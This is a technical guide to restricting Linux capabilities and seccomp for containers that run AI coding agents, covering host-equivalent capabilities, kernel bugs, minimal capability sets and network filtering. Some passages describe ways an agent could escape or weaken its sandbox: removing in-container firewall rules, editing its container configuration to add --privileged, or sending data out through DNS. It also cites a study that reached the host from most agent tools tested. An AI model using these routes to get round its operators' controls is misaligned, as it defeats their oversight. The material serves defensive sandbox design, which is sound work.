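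| SYS_PTRACE | Debugging | Other processes in the container | Sharing the host's process-ID namespace makes it host-equivalent | Attack surface |
| BPF | Network and system monitoring | Small programs that run in the kernel | PERFMON or NET_ADMIN allows more kinds of program | Attack surface |
| PERFMON | Finding slow code | Performance data from the whole machine | BPF extends what it can read | Attack surface |
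| NET_ADMIN | VPNs, routes, firewalls | The container's network settings | Using the host's network extends it to the host's settings | Attack surface |
| NET_RAW | Ping, packet capture | Traffic on the container's network | Using the host's network extends it to the host's traffic | Attack surface |

### Host-equivalent capabilities

SYS_ADMIN gives a process a way to reach the host's disks and exposes a large amount of kernel code. Serge Hallyn, who maintains the kernel's capability code, notes in the LWN comments that mounting exposes the code that interprets filesystem formats. A malformed disk image could crash the kernel or do worse damage, even if the process that mounts it never touches the host's disks.

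The other layers sometimes still block a program that has an added capability. Docker gives the example of sshfs, which makes a directory on another computer appear local. It needs both SYS_ADMIN for the mount and access to a particular device, and it fails if the operator grants only one. The device controller blocks sshfs only because sshfs does not try to change the controller's rules, as a hostile process with SYS_ADMIN might.

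SYS_MODULE gives a container the most direct access to the host. The Gentoo Wiki's *Hardened/Overview of POSIX capabilities* describes it as permission to modify the kernel "without limit". Once a module is running, none of the container's layers restricts it, so the main obstacle is a host that accepts only modules with a trusted signature. This restriction is useful, but it is set on the host, so a reviewer cannot see it in the container's configuration.

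SYS_RAWIO gives a process direct access to hardware. Karlosoft's *Manual of CAPABILITIES(7)*, a copy of an older edition of the Linux manual page, lists operations on input and output ports and access to a file that shows the kernel's memory among the things this capability allows. On x86 computers, the processor uses these ports to control devices. A process with permission to use them can send instructions to the hardware without opening a device file, so the cgroup device controller cannot block them.

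Docker masks the file that shows the kernel's memory, but not the I/O ports. What a process can do with the ports depends on the machine, and some processor types may not have them. If the host is a virtual machine, the ports belong to its virtual hardware. Lockdown, an optional kernel mode that limits even root, blocks direct port access. SYS_RAWIO is therefore harder to use than SYS_MODULE, but these conditions come from the host rather than the container, so a reviewer should check the host before relying on them.

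DAC_READ_SEARCH permits `open_by_handle_at`, a system call that opens a file by an identifier instead of a path. Docker describes this call as the cause of an old container breakout. DAC_OVERRIDE, which is in Docker's default set, does not permit the call. DAC_READ_SEARCH looks harmless by comparison because both capabilities let a process ignore file permissions, but DAC_READ_SEARCH does so only for reading files and searching directories.

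The `open_by_handle_at` call does not need a path, so it can reach host files that the mount namespace hides if the container can see any part of the filesystem that holds them, for example through a shared directory. Docker's filter normally blocks the call but allows it when an operator adds DAC_READ_SEARCH. The agent's code may then be able to read the host's password hashes and private keys. It may also be able to modify them, because DAC_OVERRIDE already lets the process ignore write permissions. A backup tool that needs only one directory does not justify this risk.

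SYS_BOOT lets a process request a restart and load a new kernel for the machine to start later. If a process in its own process-ID namespace requests a restart, Linux stops only the processes in that namespace, so an ordinary container shuts itself down and the host keeps running. No namespace limits loading a kernel, and whoever chooses the kernel the host runs controls everything on the host.

Docker lists both rebooting and loading a new kernel under SYS_BOOT, but its seccomp profile may conditionally allow only one of them. A reviewer should check whether the installed version still blocks the kernel-loading calls, `kexec_load` and the newer `kexec_file_load`. If it blocks both, SYS_BOOT adds little risk in an otherwise ordinary container. If the filter is off or a custom profile allows these calls, SYS_BOOT is host-equivalent unless the host's lockdown mode or another restriction blocks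 the new kernel.

### When SYS_PTRACE reaches the host

SYS_PTRACE lets a process inspect and control processes it would not normally have permission to access. A debugger uses it to pause a program, read its memory and change its data. The capability applies only to processes visible in the container, so which processes it affects depends mainly on the process-ID namespace.

In an ordinary container, code with SYS_PTRACE can inspect only the container's own processes. This can still be a problem if the operator runs something there that the agent should not see. For example, a sandbox may keep an access token in a helper program that runs under a different user ID, and code with SYS_PTRACE can read the token from the helper's memory.

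An operator may share the host's process-ID namespace with a container so that a monitoring tool can see every process on the machine. If SYS_PTRACE is also added, root in that container can try to take control of the host's root processes, which makes the capability host-equivalent. Docker's AppArmor profile may block this, depending, as before, on the host. If the container instead shares another container's process-ID namespace, the capability extends to that container's processes.

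SYS_PTRACE also allows the calls that read and write another process's memory directly. Docker blocks the `ptrace` call itself only on kernels older than 4.8, where a process could use it to get around the seccomp filter. On newer kernels, a debugger often needs no added capability to trace a program it started.

### Capabilities that mainly enlarge the attack surface

BPF lets a process load small programs into the kernel, which runs them when a chosen event occurs, such as the arrival of a network packet. Monitoring tools use these programs to examine events without first copying everything to an ordinary program. Before the kernel accepts a BPF program, it runs a verifier that rejects unsafe operations, but it makes no comparable check on code loaded with SYS_MODULE.

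The verifier is complicated code, and it has to check programs that an attacker may have written to get past it. Granting BPF therefore exposes a difficult part of the kernel even if the container's other layers are intact. Docker says it blocks the `bpf` call because the programs may remain in the kernel after the process that loaded them has ended. Docker's list of blocked calls still says that the call requires SYS_ADMIN, which was correct before Linux 5.8.

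PERFMON lets a process measure where programs spend their time and how they use the processor. These measurements can cover the whole machine, including other containers. Docker blocks the main call for them, `perf_event_open`, because it "could leak a lot of information on the host". Adding PERFMON therefore risks exposing much more information than an agent needs to find a slow function in its own program.

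BPF and PERFMON need to be assessed as a pair, because a reviewer who considered each capability on its own could miss the risk of combining them. A copy of the manual page from CS50, a Harvard computing course, lists some BPF operations among those that PERFMON permits. With both capabilities, a process can load tracing programs that read the kernel's memory. The pair does not strictly meet the definition of host-equivalent, since reading memory does not itself give control of the host, but the memory contains passwords and keys that may.

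NET_ADMIN normally lets a container change only its own network settings. In Docker's example, a command that creates a virtual network interface fails in a default container but works with NET_ADMIN added. According to the Gentoo Wiki, the capability also allows reading and writing device-specific registers. These registers belong to real network hardware, so this access matters mainly when a container uses the host's network.

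NET_ADMIN can also let an agent disable a safeguard without affecting the host. Some operators set firewall rules inside the container's network namespace to limit which servers an agent can contact. An agent with NET_ADMIN can remove those rules. The operator can avoid this by enforcing the limits outside the container, where the agent's capability does not apply.

Kerrisk found 395 uses of NET_ADMIN in Linux 3.2, second only to SYS_ADMIN, and all of them were in the kernel's networking code and network drivers. NET_ADMIN therefore controls a narrower area than SYS_ADMIN, but it still exposes a lot of kernel code.

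NET_RAW lets a process build its own network packets and read packets as they arrive. Ping and packet-capture programs traditionally use it. A process with NET_RAW can put a false sender address on its packets, which may let it impersonate other containers on the same network. Docker grants NET_RAW by default, so operators rarely have to justify it.

A 2026 kernel bug is a reason to reconsider allowing NET_RAW. According to the *CVE-2026-31415* record in CIRCL's vulnerability database, any task with that capability could crash the whole system through a fault in the kernel's IPv6 code. The record doesn't mention a takeover, but a crash would also stop every other agent on the machine.

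According to the same record, an ordinary user can obtain NET_RAW by creating a user namespace and a network namespace, if the host allows it. Dropping NET_RAW from a container is therefore fully effective against this bug only if the agent also cannot create new user namespaces. Docker's default seccomp profile blocks their creation unless the operator has turned the profile off or added SYS_ADMIN.

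### A kernel bug behind NET_ADMIN

OSV's *CVE-2026-72018* (2026), a database record that reproduces the kernel developers' notice, describes a more serious example, a missing check in code that lets programs on one machine exchange data through shared buffers. The code did not check whether data would fit in a buffer before copying it there, so it could overwrite kernel memory beyond the buffer's end. The hardware that this code imitates enforces such limits itself. The developers fixed the bug by making the kernel reject requests that go past the end.

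The bug first appeared in Linux 6.10, and versions 6.12.97, 6.18.40 and 7.1.5 contain the fix for their respective release series. Cybernews' *Onslaught of Linux kernel bugs forces cyber pros to rethink security boundaries* reports that a user with system-wide NET_ADMIN could use the bug to become root, according to XBOW, the company whose automated system found it. The official entry, NVD's *CVE-2026-72018 Detail* (2026), includes the kernel developers' description but does not mention NET_ADMIN.

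"System-wide" here means that a process holds NET_ADMIN in the initial user namespace, not just in a user namespace of its own. Root in an ordinary Docker container holds its capabilities in the initial namespace, so the bug is relevant to containers with NET_ADMIN, but this does not prove that code inside one can use the bug to reach the host. Cybernews says only that malware in such a container could "in theory" compromise the host, and XBOW withheld the technical details.

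OSV lists a severity score of 7.8 out of 10 for the bug, which is high, while Red Hat's *CVE-2026-72018 kernel* (2026) rates it medium. The 7.8 is based on an attacker needing only low privileges. The bug requires system-wide NET_ADMIN, which fits the high-privileges setting better, and with that setting the scoring formula gives 6.7, a medium score. This may explain Red Hat's lower rating. For an agent container with NET_ADMIN, the higher score is the better guide because the agent's code already has the privilege that an attacker would otherwise have to obtain.

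The history of the affected code shows why it is hard to estimate how much risk a capability adds. According to Cybernews, the code belonged to a feature for IBM mainframes that few people had examined, and a redesign made it available on ordinary x86 computers. If an operator approved NET_ADMIN for an agent on Linux 6.9 and later updated the host to 6.10, the update would introduce the bug without changing the container's configuration.

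Updating to a fixed version removes this bug, but not necessarily others in the same code. Red Hat (2026) also tracks CVE-2026-74513, a timing error in how the code counts the users of a shared buffer. It is unclear which capability, if any, an attacker would need to exploit it. Leaving NET_ADMIN out of a container that does not need it also protects against undiscovered bugs that can only be exploited with that capability.

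## Building a minimal capability set from zero

The case for leaving out NET_ADMIN also applies to the 14 capabilities that Docker grants by default. According to Datadog Security Labs' *container security fundamentals part 3*, the default set is meant to let most workloads run while leaving out capabilities that could lead to privilege escalation. Because the set has to suit most software, it contains more than any one program needs. Tenable's *5.4 Ensure that Linux kernel capabilities are restricted within containers*, another check based on the CIS Docker Benchmark, advises operators to remove every capability a container does not need. It singles out NET_RAW because a container could use it to forge sender addresses.

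An operator can remove unneeded capabilities by name, or drop all capabilities and add back the needed ones. Red Hat prefers the second approach because the operator doesn't have to remember which capabilities to remove. It notes that the specification for runc, the program Docker uses to start containers, keeps only AUDIT_WRITE, KILL and NET_BIND_SERVICE.

Starting from zero also makes a configuration easier to read, because the capabilities it names are the only ones the container has. If the defaults are kept, the reader also has to know what they include. *Red-Teaming the Agentic Red-Team* (Pasquini, Bazyli et al., 2026) examines 12 open-source agents that carry out security tests by attacking a target system. It lists NET_RAW as an extra privilege for five of them and states that Docker containers cannot use raw sockets by default. Docker's own table includes NET_RAW in the default set,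 so adding it to an ordinary container changes nothing.

### The procedure

1. Drop every capability with `--cap-drop=ALL`.
2. Run the agent as an ordinary user with `--user`, and make that user the owner of the directories it works in.
3. Turn on no-new-privileges with `--security-opt`.
4. Keep Docker's default seccomp profile.
5. Run the real workload, including slow and rare parts such as a clean build and the full test suite.
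6. When a task fails, find out which operation the kernel refused and why. Add a capability only if the task cannot work without it.
7. Once everything works, remove each added capability in turn and run the workload again.

The last step is there because an operator who tries several changes while troubleshooting one fault can easily leave a capability enabled that fixed nothing.

No-new-privileges is a flag that the kernel can set on a process. The Linux kernel documentation's *No New Privileges Flag* explains that a program can normally start with privileges its parent did not have. The main examples are programs that run as another user or group, such as sudo, and programs whose files carry capabilities. With the flag set, the kernel starts these programs without the extra privileges. A process passes the flag to its children, and none of them can remove it. Linux has had the flag since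 version 3.5.

The no-new-privileges flag is still useful after all capabilities are dropped. With an empty bounding set, a set-user-ID-root program gains no capabilities, but it still runs as user 0, which owns most of the files in the container. The flag also prevents this switch to user 0. It does not remove privileges a process already has, so it does little to limit an agent that starts as root.

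Docker recommends leaving the default seccomp profile unchanged. Some of the profile's rules depend on the container's capabilities, so dropping capabilities can only make the filter stricter.

Each trial needs a new container because the capabilities of a running one cannot be changed, according to an older Red Hat guide. This takes time, but it also keeps an operator from casually giving an agent more capabilities in the middle of a task.

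A trial never covers everything an agent might do, because the model may later choose a tool it did not use before. The sandbox should keep blocking the new operation until the operator decides whether to allow it. The agent's explanation of the failure is weak evidence of the cause, because a language model that reads "Operation not permitted" may suggest `--privileged`, as many people online do, even if no capability is missing.

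### The 14 defaults one by one

| Capability | What uses it | Does a code-running agent need it? |
|---|---|---|
| CHOWN | Installers that set a file's owner | Only to install system packages |
| DAC_OVERRIDE | Root working on other users' files | Rarely, and sources disagree about installation |
| FOWNER | Installers that change the permissions of other users' files | Only to install system packages |
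| FSETID | Installers that mark a program to run as another user or group | Only to install some packages |
| KILL | Root stopping other users' processes | Not if everything runs as one user |
| SETGID | Programs that switch to another group | Not if the container starts as an ordinary user |
| SETUID | Servers that start as root and then switch user; su and sudo | Not if the container starts as an ordinary user |
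| SETPCAP | Programs that change their own capability sets | Not if Docker has already dropped them |
| NET_BIND_SERVICE | Servers on ports below 1024 | No; a test server can use a higher port |
| NET_RAW | Some versions of ping, packet capture | Not for ordinary coding |
| SYS_CHROOT | Programs that change which directory they treat as the top of the file tree | No |
| MKNOD | Programs that create device files | No |
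| AUDIT_WRITE | Login programs, su and sudo | No |
| SETFCAP | Installers that attach capabilities to a program's file | Only to install some packages |

An agent that runs as an ordinary user normally already works without any of Docker's 14 default capabilities. Dropping them affects only programs that would raise the agent's privileges, such as sudo, so starting from zero may break less than an operator expects.

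Red Hat is especially critical of DAC_OVERRIDE. It estimates that fewer than ten programs in its distribution need the capability, and quotes its security standards expert Steve Grubb as saying "nothing should need this". The one exception it mentions is an administrator repairing bad file permissions. In an agent's container, a request for DAC_OVERRIDE often means the wrong user owns the files.

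AUDIT_WRITE lets a process write to the kernel's audit log. Red Hat would drop it by default because the log has no namespace and the processes in a container are probably not trustworthy. An agent with this capability could put misleading entries in the host's log. MKNOD is also easy to drop, since Docker supplies the device files a container normally needs.

If a launcher program starts as root, prepares the container and then starts the agent as an ordinary user, it needs SETUID and SETGID to switch user, and SETPCAP to remove capabilities from its bounding set first. It is simpler to have Docker start the agent as an ordinary user with no capabilities to remove.

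Pasquini and colleagues write that the vast majority of an agent's tools work without capabilities beyond the defaults, and that an operator can know the exceptions in advance. This does not prove that the same tools would work with no capabilities at all, which an operator can only find out by testing them.

### Two Kubernetes standards

An operator can compare the resulting capability set with the *Pod Security Standards* from Kubernetes, a system that runs containers across many machines. The standards define three levels for pods, which are groups of one or more containers that Kubernetes starts together. The Privileged level has no restrictions. Baseline is designed to prevent known ways of escalating privileges while remaining easy to adopt. Restricted follows current hardening practice, with some loss of compatibility, and is for security-critical applications and less trusted users.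 An agent that runs unreviewed code resembles a less trusted user.

| | Baseline | Restricted |
|---|---|---|
| Capabilities a pod may add | Docker's defaults without NET_RAW | NET_BIND_SERVICE |
| Mask if the pod drops all and adds everything allowed | a80405fb | 400 |
| Must the pod drop all capabilities? | No | Yes |
| Running as root | Allowed | Forbidden |
| Gaining privileges by starting a program | Allowed | Forbidden |
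| Seccomp profile | The pod must not explicitly turn it off | The pod must explicitly set one |
| Privileged containers, host namespaces and host directories | Forbidden | Forbidden |

Baseline's list limits which capabilities a pod may add but does not require the pod to drop any. A pod that leaves its capabilities unchanged gets the container runtime's default set, which may include NET_RAW. Restricted requires the pod to drop all capabilities, including NET_RAW.

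Kubernetes has no standard level between Baseline and Privileged. Its documentation explains that needs above Baseline are usually specific to one application, so operators should define a policy for each case. An agent that needs SYS_PTRACE or NET_ADMIN is one such case.

Baseline also allows a short list of kernel settings, two of which can each make a capability unnecessary. One sets the lowest port on which ordinary processes may listen, and lowering it lets a server use port 80 without NET_BIND_SERVICE. The other lets chosen groups of users send pings without NET_RAW. Kubernetes considers the listed settings safe because they affect only the pod in which they are set. Docker's `--sysctl` option changes such settings for a single container.

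### A coding agent that installs packages

A coding agent might edit a project, run its tests and sometimes need a system package, such as a compiler or a database client. If the agent's user owns the project files, the agent can edit and compile code, run ordinary tests, and install Python or JavaScript libraries in the project directory without any capabilities. Installing system packages is harder because their files normally belong to root and go into directories that only root can change.

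#### Installing when the image is built

The operator can install system packages while building the container image. The build runs as root with the capabilities the installer needs and finishes before the agent starts. The agent then runs as an ordinary user with every capability dropped, so its capability mask is 0.

Red Hat recommends separating build and production permissions for several capabilities. It suggests allowing FOWNER during a build if necessary and blocking it in production. For CHOWN, it advises allowing the capability, doing the work and then removing the capability. An operator cannot remove a capability from a running container, so the practical way to follow this advice is to do the work in a separate build.

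The separation fails if the agent can write the build instructions and start the build, because its code then runs with the build's privileges. The separation also adds work when the agent needs a package that the image lacks, because somebody has to approve the package, rebuild the image and start a new container.

#### Installing at run time

Installing system packages during the agent's run normally requires root and some capabilities. One candidate set is CHOWN, DAC_OVERRIDE, FOWNER, SETGID and SETUID, which has the mask cb. All five are in Docker's default set, so this container has nine fewer capabilities than an ordinary one.

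Red Hat's advice on individual capabilities supports only part of the candidate:

| Capability | In the candidate set? | Red Hat's advice |
|---|---|---|
| CHOWN | Yes | Drop it unless the container installs packages or runs a shell |
| FOWNER | Yes | Installation tools may need it |
| DAC_OVERRIDE | Yes | Almost nothing should need it |
| SETGID, SETUID | Yes | Needed by programs that switch user or group |
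| FSETID | No | Probably unnecessary unless the container runs an installation |
| SETFCAP | No | Installations during a build may need it |

Debian's package manager, apt, shows why the candidate includes three capabilities that Red Hat does not link to installation. Apt normally uses SETUID and SETGID to switch to a separate ordinary user before downloading packages, so that a malicious download cannot immediately attack a root process. It may also need DAC_OVERRIDE, because the downloaded files pass through a directory private to that user, which root cannot enter without this capability. An operator can tell apt to download as root, which may reduce the capabilities it needs but removes the protection of using a separate user.

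The candidate set lacks FSETID and SETFCAP, which could cause less obvious problems. Some packages mark a program to run with a particular group's rights. If the installer lacks FSETID and does not belong to that group, the kernel can clear the mark and still report success, so the installation appears to work but the program later lacks access it needs. Without SETFCAP, attaching capabilities to a file fails with an error, which stops some packages' installation scripts but not others. With no-new-privileges on, neither the group mark nor file capabilities would give the agent's programs extra rights, so losing them usually matters less than a failed installation.

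The candidate set therefore needs testing with the project's own packages and Linux distribution. If it fails, adding FSETID and SETFCAP gives 800000db, which is still a subset of the default set. KILL may also be needed, for example if a package's script starts a server as one user and stops it as root.

#### Comparing the two

| | Installed in the image | Installed at run time |
|---|---|---|
| Agent's mask | 0 | cb, if the candidate set is enough |
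| Agent's user | Ordinary | Root |
| Kubernetes Baseline | Meets the capability rule | Meets the capability rule |
| Kubernetes Restricted | Can meet it | Cannot meet it |
| Files in a shared host directory | Their permissions limit the agent | The agent can ignore their permissions |
| A package nobody expected | Needs a new image | The agent can install it at once |

None of the capabilities in the run-time set is host-equivalent by itself. Its main weakness is the effect of DAC_OVERRIDE on a shared directory.

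Some operators try to get both benefits by running the agent as an ordinary user and letting it install packages through sudo, which requires turning off no-new-privileges. Limiting sudo to the installer offers little protection. Packages can contain scripts that the installer runs as root, so an agent that can choose or create a package can choose what runs as root. Installing packages in the image is better unless the agent's tasks are too varied for the operator to prepare for.

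### When an error points to the wrong cause

Adding a capability can fix an error even when the task doesn't need that capability. Suppose user 1000 owns a project directory on the host, and the operator shares it with a container that runs as root with no capabilities. Root cannot write to the directory, because without DAC_OVERRIDE the kernel applies ordinary file permissions to root as well. Adding DAC_OVERRIDE fixes the problem, but so does running the container as user 1000, which needs no capability.

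Error messages help only a little in telling such cases apart. Linux usually reports "Operation not permitted" when a process lacks a privilege and "Permission denied" when a file's permissions or a security module block it, but there are many exceptions. Docker describes the error from its seccomp filter as "Permission Denied", and Docker's mounting example prints the same words although the missing capability is SYS_ADMIN. The sshfs program prints "Operation not permitted" both when it lacks SYS_ADMIN and when it lacks access to its device.

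An operator can use a tracing program such as strace to see which system call failed, on which file and with which error. A trace still does not show which layer refused the call, so the operator has to check the possible causes:

- **Seccomp.** Docker's list of blocked calls shows whether a capability is involved. For io_uring and the keyring, the list names no capability, and adding one will not help.
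- **A security module.** AppArmor and SELinux usually record refusals in the host's log. On a host with SELinux, the files in a shared directory may have a label that containers cannot use. Docker leaves these labels alone by default but can change them when it mounts the directory. DAC_OVERRIDE does not get around a wrong label.
- **File ownership.** The operator can compare the owner and permissions of the file with the user that the process runs as, and check the directories above the file too.
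- **The bounding set.** Some program files carry capabilities that the kernel must make effective as soon as the program starts. If the bounding set lacks one of them, the kernel refuses to start the program at all, according to the Linux manual. A version of ping that carries NET_RAW can fail in this way even if it could have sent its packets without the capability.

Other tools record every capability check the kernel makes. Their output can include capabilities a program doesn't need, because the kernel often checks for a capability and continues even if the process lacks it. For example, when a process requests memory, the kernel may check for SYS_ADMIN to decide whether the process can use a small reserve kept for administrators. Most programs fail this check and still run normally. An operator who copied every capability from such a log into the configuration might grant SYS_ADMIN unnecessarily.

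The default capabilities also depend on the software that starts the container. *Linux Capabilities in Docker and Podman* (Cao, 2024) explains that Podman's default set is stricter than Docker's, so a Podman user may see permission errors that a Docker user cannot reproduce. Cao's example is sudo, which cannot use AUDIT_WRITE under Podman. Dropping all capabilities and adding each needed one by name removes this difference, though the two programs may still use different seccomp profiles.

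### Capabilities that never take effect

Adding the right capability sometimes has no effect, usually because the agent runs as a non-root user. Docker's `--cap-add` puts the capability in the container's bounding set but not in the ambient set, where it would have to be for a non-root user's programs to use it.

An ordinary user can still use the capability through a program whose file carries it. Datadog Security Labs demonstrates this with a web server that can listen on port 80 once its file has the necessary capability. In an agent's container, no-new-privileges normally prevents this, because the agent's shell started without the capability and a program started from the shell cannot gain it.

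Kubernetes' Restricted standard contains the same conflict. It permits NET_BIND_SERVICE but forbids root and privilege escalation, so a server that an agent starts from its shell would normally be unable to use the capability. Lowering the minimum port that unprivileged processes may listen on is more reliable.

The mistake can become dangerous if the operator responds by adding more capabilities or switching to `--privileged`. The operator should remove from the configuration any capability that had no effect. Otherwise it stays in the bounding set, and a later change that starts the agent as root or turns off no-new-privileges could make it usable.

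### Whether the agent may be root

Pasquini and colleagues consider it "mostly irrelevant" to security whether an agent's commands run as root inside the container. They make an exception for containers with other insecure settings, such as access to the Docker socket, the file programs use to send commands to the Docker daemon. The Kubernetes Restricted standard is stricter and forbids running as root regardless of other settings.

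One argument for the first view is that the kernel checks capabilities, not the user ID, for most privileged operations. Root with an empty bounding set cannot mount a disk, load a kernel module or bypass file permissions. Pasquini and colleagues also design their system to assume that an attacker controls everything in the container where the agent runs commands. They keep secrets out of that container and treat it as disposable, so what root can change there matters little to them.

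Root keeps some advantages even without capabilities. Without a user namespace, the container's root owns any files in a shared directory that belong to the host's root. For some kernel files under /proc and /sys, the kernel checks only the user ID, so their protection depends on Docker's read-only mounts. Inside the container, root can replace programs and stop any monitoring tool that runs as root.

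Running as root also makes mistakes in the capability list more serious. If an operator adds SYS_ADMIN by mistake, every program root starts can use it, while an ordinary user's programs normally cannot.

Pasquini and colleagues also give a reason for caution. All the agents they tested ran commands as root, which they say further weakens the separation from the host and defeats any defences inside the container. Root can be mostly irrelevant, then, only if the rest of the configuration is strict, and in their sample it seldom was. Eight of the nine tools that used containers had extra privileges or access to the host in at least one container. The researchers found a way to reach the host with ten of the twelve tools, although three of those had no sandbox.

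Kubernetes' rule is the better default because it protects operators who have unknowingly made another mistake, and an agent whose packages are already in its image loses little by running as an ordinary user. The rule works only if the agent cannot easily become root again. Two of the tools that Pasquini and colleagues examined allowed sudo without a password, so running as an ordinary user would provide almost no protection unless no-new-privileges was on.

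If an agent must install system packages at run time, root with a small capability set can be acceptable. The operator should then keep the Docker socket out of the container and share only host directories that the agent may read and change.

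## Agent tasks that seem to need more privilege

Requests for extra privileges in agent containers mostly come from a few tasks: debugging, network filtering, running a browser or a second sandbox, using a device, and running Docker itself. Published configurations for these tasks often grant far more privileges than the task uses, and operators copy them. Fewer privileges are usually enough, but granting only those tends to be less convenient or take more setup.

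### Debugging and profiling

A container that runs a debugger usually gets SYS_PTRACE and has its seccomp profile disabled. Debian's *devcontainer.json*, which configures a development container for the networking library libnet, includes both settings and follows a Microsoft template for C++ projects. Docker also uses both in its example of debugging a program in another container.

A coding agent mostly debugs programs that it has just built and started. Linux allows this without SYS_PTRACE if the debugger and the program run as the same user and the program has no capabilities that the debugger lacks. Docker's default seccomp filter blocks the `ptrace` call only on kernels before 4.8, where a tracing program could change a system call after it had passed the filter. Newer kernels apply the filter after the tracing program has made its changes.

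Running the debugger gdb can make it look as if a privilege is missing. Gdb tries to turn off the random placement of a program in memory, using a form of the `personality` call that Docker's filter blocks. It then prints a warning and continues, and one of its settings stops the attempt. Either way, memory addresses differ between runs.

Attaching a debugger to a program that is already running can also fail. Ubuntu and some other distributions enable Yama, a security module that normally lets a process trace only programs it started, or their children. The agent can avoid this by starting the program under the debugger, but if a server has already hung, restarting it may lose the fault the agent wanted to examine.

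Debugging a program in another container can justify SYS_PTRACE. In Docker's example, the debugging container joins only the target container's process-ID namespace, which exposes far fewer processes than joining the host's. On a current kernel, the operator should first try debugging with the seccomp profile left on.

Operators often add PERFMON or SYS_ADMIN for profiling because Docker's default seccomp filter blocks `perf_event_open`. An agent looking for a slow function in its own program can usually use the language's built-in profiler, such as those in Python and Node.js. These profilers need no added privilege, but they slow the program down and cannot read the processor's hardware counters.

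If a task needs the counters, a custom seccomp profile can allow `perf_event_open` without granting PERFMON. The kernel's rules normally limit the agent to measuring its own user's programs, and some distributions forbid even that. Allowing the call grants much less than PERFMON does, but it still lets the agent reach more kernel code.

### Filtering the agent's network traffic

Operators who let an agent work unattended have good reason to limit which servers it can contact. They commonly do this with a firewall inside the container, which needs the NET_ADMIN capability and often NET_RAW.

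The AI company Anthropic provides a reference development container for its coding agent, Claude Code. A code editor builds this kind of container from files in the project and runs its terminal inside. According to Anthropic's *Development containers*, the configuration adds NET_ADMIN and NET_RAW so that a script can block outbound traffic except to an approved list of destinations. The document also says that Claude Code itself needs neither the script nor the capabilities, and that operators can rely on their own network controls instead.

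#### Whether the agent can change its own rules

In this container the agent runs as an ordinary user, so its shell does not have NET_ADMIN, even though it is in the bounding set. To change the firewall rules, the agent would have to run something as root. At least one version of the reference image lets the ordinary user run only the firewall script through sudo without a password. The agent cannot edit that script, so the firewall is safer than it looks from the capability list.

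The arrangement still has weaknesses. Sudo works only if no-new-privileges is off, so the operator gives up that protection for the whole container. A flaw in sudo or the script could give the agent root with NET_ADMIN. Some other published templates let the agent's user run any command through sudo, so the agent can remove the rules.

OpenAI's coding agent, Codex, once had a similar sudo rule. Bolin (2025), in *fix: do not grant "node" user sudo access*, removed it by having the launcher run the firewall script as root from outside the container. The agent's user no longer needs sudo, so the operator can turn on no-new-privileges. But NET_ADMIN remains in the container's bounding set, so an agent that became root in some other way could still change the firewall rules.

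The agent may also be able to change the configuration used the next time its container starts. A development container's settings file is usually in the project directory, which the agent can write to. An agent could add `--privileged` to that file, and the editor would apply it at the next rebuild. The template from Trail of Bits, a security company, mounts the configuration directory read-only to prevent this. The same precaution suits any file that controls how the container starts, such as a custom seccomp profile.

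#### Moving the filter outside

A separate container can set up the agent's firewall. Docker lets two containers share a network namespace, so a helper container with NET_ADMIN can install the rules and the agent's container can run without that capability. The rules apply to both containers, but only the helper can change them. The helper has to finish installing the rules before the agent starts, or the agent will briefly have unrestricted network access.

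The agent also can't change firewall rules on the host, but these rules have to work alongside the ones Docker manages. Docker warns, for example, that a published container port can be reachable from other machines even if the operator blocked it with UFW, a common firewall program. An operator should therefore test host rules from inside a container.

Firewalls of this kind filter by network address, but operators usually think in domain names, such as a package registry's. If a script looks up the registry's address only once, the firewall may block the registry after that address changes. OpenAI's *Agent approvals & security* calls its own example firewall a starting point and advises operators to add protection against misleading or outdated name lookups. Wang and Zheng point out that an approved address may also serve sites the operator did not approve.

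A proxy makes connections on the agent's behalf and can check the requested domain name each time. Anthropic's *Configure the sandboxed Bash tool* describes a proxy that runs outside the sandbox and blocks each domain until the user approves it. In Docker, an operator can put the agent on an internal network where the proxy is the only route out of it.

Anthropic's proxy checks the domain name but does not look inside encrypted traffic, so an agent can still send data to an approved site that accepts uploads. Wang and Zheng's *Sandlock* can also restrict requests by type and path, but doing this for encrypted traffic requires programs in the sandbox to trust an extra certificate. Operators should also control DNS lookups, because an agent can use them to send data out.

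| Where the filter is set up | Added capabilities in the agent's container | Can root there change it? | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inside, through sudo | NET_ADMIN, often NET_RAW | Yes | No-new-privileges must be off |
| Inside, by a launcher on the host | NET_ADMIN, often NET_RAW | Yes | The launcher must run at every start |
| In a helper container | None | No | The helper must finish first |
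| On the host | None | No | The rules must work alongside Docker's |
| In a proxy | None | No | Programs must be able to use a proxy |

For a new sandbox, a proxy on an internal network is usually the best choice. An in-container firewall is still better than an open network, especially on a laptop with no other network controls.

### Browsers and sandboxes inside the container

Some programs build their own sandboxes. Chromium-based browsers confine the code that handles each web page, and coding agents such as Claude Code and Codex can confine each command they run. On Linux, these programs typically create a user namespace to do this, which Docker's default filter blocks. People usually respond by adding SYS_ADMIN, turning off the filter, or both.

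Docker's default seccomp filter blocks programs from creating user namespaces. In Docker's example of running a container without the filter, a program creates a user namespace and becomes root inside it with no added capability. Adding a host-equivalent capability to get past the filter isn't worth the risk.

#### Browsers

A browser usually needs only a seccomp profile slightly wider than Docker's default. The operator copies the default profile and allows the calls that create user namespaces. If the container has dropped all capabilities, the profile may also have to allow `chroot`, which the default normally permits only with SYS_CHROOT. The browser makes this call inside its own user namespace.

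A custom profile needs maintenance because it replaces Docker's profile entirely. Docker blocked the cryptographic sockets in response to a 2026 vulnerability, but a copy of its profile made in 2025 would not have included that change. The wider profile also lets every process in the container create user namespaces, and through them reach kernel code that requires NET_ADMIN or NET_RAW.

Many guides instead use `--no-sandbox` to turn off the browser's sandbox. This adds no privilege to the container, but a malicious web page that exploits the browser can then reach whatever the browser's user account can, including source code and access tokens. This risk is serious for an agent that visits unchecked pages.

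The operator can reduce the risk by running the browser in a separate container that holds no secrets and letting the agent control it over the network. The browser container needs its own limits on network access, and the operator must block other programs from the control connection, since anyone who can use that connection can control the browser.

#### Sandboxes for individual commands

Claude Code and Codex use bubblewrap to confine commands on Linux. *Running Codex CLI in Devcontainers and Docker Sandboxes* (Vaughan, 2026) lists three ways to make bubblewrap work in a container, "from most to least secure". The first adds SYS_ADMIN and turns off the seccomp profile.

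That ranking considers only the inner sandbox. The option gives each command a stronger inner sandbox but greatly weakens the container around it. Code that escapes the inner sandbox, or that the agent runs outside it, is in a container with a host-equivalent capability and no filter.

Bubblewrap is harder to run in a container than a browser is because it also mounts a new root filesystem and switches to it with the `pivot_root` system call. Docker's system call filter blocks `pivot_root` without tying it to any capability, so adding SYS_ADMIN probably does not unblock it. This may be why guides also turn the filter off.

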